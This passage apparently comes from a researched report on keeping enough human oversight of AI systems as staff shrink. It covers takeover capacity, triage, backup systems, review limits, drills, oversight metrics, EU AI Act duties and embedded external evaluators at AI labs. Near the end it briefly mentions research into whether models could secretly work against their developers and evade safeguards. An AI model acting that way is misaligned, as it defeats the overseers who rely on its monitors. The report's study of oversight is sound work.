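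With 20% of the staff, unchanged speed and three times the volume, that is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 3, or about 7%.

| Staff | Cases per day | Speed compared with before | Share done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100% | 33% |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 20 | 300 | 100% | 7% |
| 20 | 300 | 70% | 5% |

Even if the firm had kept everyone, people could do only a third of the work because its volume has risen so much. The cuts reduce that share by four-fifths, to 7%. The 20 people left could raise it to 10% by working 50% longer hours, but few could keep that up for long.

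The team can still prevent much of the harm if it chooses its cases well. Suppose 15 of the 300 daily cases are urgent, such as a patient waiting for an insurer to approve an operation. If 20 people take cases in the order they arrive, they will reach only about one of the 15. Sorting all 300 first, at three minutes each, would take 15 hours, or nearly two people's working day. The other 18 people could then handle all 15 urgent cases and three more.

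Doubling the team to 40 without sorting the cases would help far less, since the team would still reach only about two urgent cases a day. But faded skills would matter more, because at 70% of their old speed, the 18 people could finish about 13 of the 15 urgent cases.

Sorting also takes judgement. If staff overlook five of 15 urgent cases, those five people wait with the routine cases. An experienced claims handler may recognise the danger in an ordinary-looking request where a new employee may notice only a missing form. While the AI is still working, it could label each case by urgency and store the list somewhere staff can reach. That would save time after a power failure, but if the firm had switched the AI off because its judgement was bad, staff could not trust its labels.

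The other 280 cases a day would have to wait. After five days the backlog would be about 1,400. If the firm could run extra copies of the AI once it was working again, it might clear the backlog within a day or two, so a short interruption to routine work may do little lasting harm.

### Falling back on another AI, an older version or a pause

If the AI is switched off, firms may not need people to take over most of the work. They can switch to another company's AI, return to an earlier version of their own or pause the service. A firm that has tested these options could reasonably keep fewer people in reserve. The case of the Finnish accounting firm gives this view some support, since its trouble began when it withdrew a working program. The accountants asked for the same functions in the new system, and a second program with those functions would probably have prevented the errors.

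A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Suppose each of two AI systems is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If instead a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they both use, both are down about 0.11% of the time. That is roughly nine and a half hours a year, about eleven times as long.

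Wrong answers can have shared causes too. A second AI that reads the same outdated wiki page may repeat the first one's mistake. If an attacker has stolen a password that both use, switching to the second won't keep the attacker out. Models from different companies can also make similar errors, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for forecasting. And someone has to judge whether the replacement does the job properly, so switching can add oversight work just when staff are busy with the original failure.

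Going back to an earlier version of the AI works when an update caused the fault, but not when the fault is older and nobody had noticed it. The earlier version may also be unable to read newer records, or its provider may have withdrawn it.

Pausing an AI system requires the least human skill, and sometimes a pause is enough. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States in November 2026 after a ban in California. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. It could stop this part of its service without finding people to drive the cars.

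But a pause can itself take work. When Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, it still had to get its cars off the streets. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. Waymo had also delayed the suspension so that passengers could finish their trips.

Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. Aircraft in flight, hospital wards and power grids have to be kept stable instead. If a failure develops within seconds, people can't take over in time, so the response must be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build a system if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

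Most software teams have an easier choice, because they can stop merging AI-written changes for days or weeks while the existing program runs. The pause is harder to maintain if attackers find a security hole, because engineers then have to fix the code without the AI. They may be reading that code for the first time if AI agents both wrote and reviewed it.

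## What would keep enough oversight in place?

A firm can narrow its oversight gap by giving reviewers less to check or by helping them check more. Laws and outside assessors can push it to do so. Most of these measures take time or money, and few have been properly tested.

### What developers found most helpful

Newman and colleagues showed developers 14 measures for easing the strain on code review. Developers marked the ones they had used or seen, then picked the two that had helped most. The table gives eight of the 14.

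| Measure | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what a change is for | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| The firm blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% |
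| The firm assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The firm runs training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

The top choice moves work from the reviewer to the author, who checks the change by hand or with an AI reviewer before asking a colleague to review it. In the earlier example, ten engineers could review only 120 of the 240 changes that arrived each week. If authors spend 15 minutes checking each change, and this cuts each later review from 40 minutes to 30, the team can review 160. But the authors' checks take 60 hours in total, while the 40 extra reviews would have taken about 27 hours at the old pace. The measure is therefore worthwhile only if authors catch errors themselves, including some in the 80 changes that still get no review. Newman and colleagues also caution that authors and reviewers see code differently, so a check by the author may not free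 the reviewer to think about design.

About a third of developers who had seen people or hours added put that measure in their top two, compared with two-thirds for authors' own checks. Extra reviewers may add little if they don't know the files. Training sessions did best, at roughly four in five, but few developers had seen any, and those who had seen only one or two measures had few to choose from. Newman and colleagues stress that measures people find helpful haven't necessarily been shown to work.

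Developers also ranked eight ways of managing their own attention. Setting aside more time for review tied for first with being selective about what to check within a change. Matching how carefully they read a change to its risk came fourth. Concentrating on risky changes takes little extra effort, but pointing reviewers at one problem can make them worse at noticing others.

### Tying AI output to review capacity

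A firm could also limit how much AI-written code it merges. The limit would depend on how many reviews the team can do and what share of changes needs one:

weekly limit = reviews the team can do ÷ share of changes that need human review

If the team can do 120 reviews a week and half of all changes need one, it can merge 240 changes a week. If the firm lays off three of the ten engineers, the team can do 84 reviews and the limit falls to 168 changes. The managers who approved the layoffs would notice the lost output within a week, instead of learning from customers months later that oversight had been lost.

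The weak point is the share of changes that need human review. Managers could bring the limit back to 240 by setting that share at 35%. A firm could guard against this by having someone outside the team decide which categories of change need review and recording every revision to those categories. Chan and colleagues propose a similar record, a list of the actions an AI may take and the human approval each one needs. In their survey, Newman and colleagues didn't ask about limits on the number of changes, so it provides no evidence on how well those limits work.

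### Drills and junior training

Takeover drills would show whether staff can still do the work. They could handle a sample of cases by hand while the AI keeps running, then compare the two sets of answers. The comparison matters because the Finnish accountants seemed to manage without their software until clients and the tax agency found the errors. A team of 20 that spent four half-days a year on drills would use 320 hours, or about 1% of its working time. Drills might help less in offices, where people usually have more time to react.

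Training juniors costs much more. To keep its number of experts steady, a firm needs roughly this many people in training:

juniors = experts × share who leave each year × years of training

For the firm in the earlier example, with 40 senior engineers, that is 24 juniors. If it expected AI to halve its need for experts, it could train 12 instead of stopping altogether. The juniors would also have to do some of the thinking themselves instead of handing whole tasks to AI.

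### Measuring oversight

A firm needs to measure oversight to know whether any of this is working. Four of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies are directly relevant, and other firms could adapt them.

| Metric | What it could reveal | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people adopt AI recommendations unchanged, and who checked them | Staff may play down the AI's part |
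| How researchers spend their time | How many hours go on reviewing AI output | Hours don't show how carefully people read |
| Retrospectives on AI output | How many errors escaped review | The investigators miss some errors too |
| Headcount by team and seniority | Where the firm has lost people who could oversee | It can rise while the oversight gap widens |

The first metric is a short survey that a company could attach to approvals it already requires, such as the sign-off for training a new model. The second would use software to record what researchers do on their screens and AI to sort the recordings into categories, which raises privacy concerns. Headcount is the easiest to collect because personnel departments already have it. But relying on it would have misled the company that He and colleagues studied, which gained reviewers while its review coverage fell.

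Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take the most effort, but they are the only one of the four that counts errors. For each piece of AI output, a company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when someone found them. A software firm could collect this in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of 300 AI-written changes merged at least three months ago, so that faults have had time to appear.
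2. Note whether each change had written comments from a person, a silent approval or no human review.
3. Have two engineers who neither wrote nor reviewed the change examine it separately, without telling them how it was reviewed.
4. Search incident reports and later fixes for defects that have already come to light.
5. Compare the defect rates for each kind of review, among changes of similar risk.

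To learn how job cuts affect oversight, the firm would also record whether the usual reviewer of those files had left. At 40 minutes per examination, the engineers would need 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time.

Using two examiners lets the firm estimate how many defects both of them missed. If the first finds a defects, the second finds b, and c of these are the same, then:

estimated total = a × b ÷ c

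Suppose two examiners check the same work and find 12 and 10 defects, with eight in common. The estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8), and they have found 14 between them, so they probably missed about one. If only four were in common, the estimate would be 30 and they would have missed about 12. The formula assumes that the two examiners' misses are independent. But subtle defects are hard for everyone to see, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

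One retrospective may cover too few changes to be conclusive. If three of 100 changes with written comments had a serious defect, compared with nine of 100 approved without comment, the difference could be due to chance. If the same rates held over four quarters, giving 12 of 400 with comments and 36 of 400 without, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,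 training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they won't cover most coding agents, because writing software isn't one of the listed uses.

Neither article sets a ratio of reviewers to decisions or a minimum time per case. Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources for oversight. The closest rule to a staffing requirement is in Article 14 and covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though uses such as policing may be exempt. An insurer or employer could therefore halve its team of overseers and still comply, if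 those who remained were competent and had authority. A regulator might argue that someone with 30 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough.

Nuclear power has much more specific rules. Under US regulations in force in 2025, a plant with a single operating reactor needed at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. One senior operator had to be in the control room at all times. To keep a licence active, an operator had to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators also took regular tests. Filling four posts around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, which is about 17 full-time jobs before counting holidays, sickness or training.

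A minimum crew suits a reactor because its operators do a similar job every day and a mistake could be catastrophic. AI systems vary far more. One reviewer for every 100 decisions might be more than a spam filter needs, but dangerously few for an insurer that uses AI to approve surgery. A fixed number could also force firms to keep staff they no longer needed because the AI had improved. Nuclear regulators themselves adjust crew sizes to the technology. In 2021 they approved a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The nuclear rules on qualifications and regular practice would be easier to copy, since they don't depend on how many decisions an AI makes.

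### When the reviewer is a formality

Requiring firms to appoint reviewers could backfire, as Green warned about government algorithms. A firm might put an employee's name on every decision, give that person no time to read anything and blame them when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

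Kasneci and Kasneci argue that organisations should test whether reviewers have real power instead of recording that a reviewer was present. They propose a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence and a clear way to override the AI. A named person would be responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the firm would decide in advance which failures must halt a release. If that person also controlled the review budget, the person responsible for a failure would be someone who could have prevented it.

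A firm can't tell real review from a formality just by counting how often reviewers override the AI, because a team that checks the work carefully and one that barely checks it can have the same override rate.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs that contain an error | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| AI outputs that reviewers override | 2% | 2% |
| AI outputs with an error that gets through | 0.5% | 8% |

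Both teams override 2% of outputs, but Team B lets through 16 times as many errors. Because the override rate can miss this difference, Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. These tests would expose Team B, provided the firm plants realistic errors and doesn't hide a bad result. Their proposals are untested, and a firm that treats review as a formality could treat the tests the same way, which is one reason to involve outsiders.

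### Assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice because outsiders who test only a finished model miss the risks that arise while a company is using it internally. They also can't see the company's procedures for the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

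Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR had tighter terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

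A larger METR assessment followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the reasoning on trust.

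The METR team was also small, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly 1,100 hours over eleven weeks. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, the agents of five employees would log 1,200 hours in one week. An assessment team of this size can examine procedures and samples, but it can't make up for missing reviewers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, which answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish without a veto. But METR still has no legal power to make Anthropic hire reviewers or stop a project, whereas the law backs a government bank examiner's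 demands.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, but welcomes it as a credible, voluntary step.

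Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. This condition matters especially for judging oversight capacity. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had time to investigate the monitors' alerts, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before it could report this.

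The assessments OpenAI has announced focus on models, safeguards and monitoring tools. Assessors could find that a monitor catches most bad behaviour without checking whether there are enough skilled people to act on its alerts. To check this, they could time how long staff take to investigate a sample of alerts and count how many of the conclusions are right.
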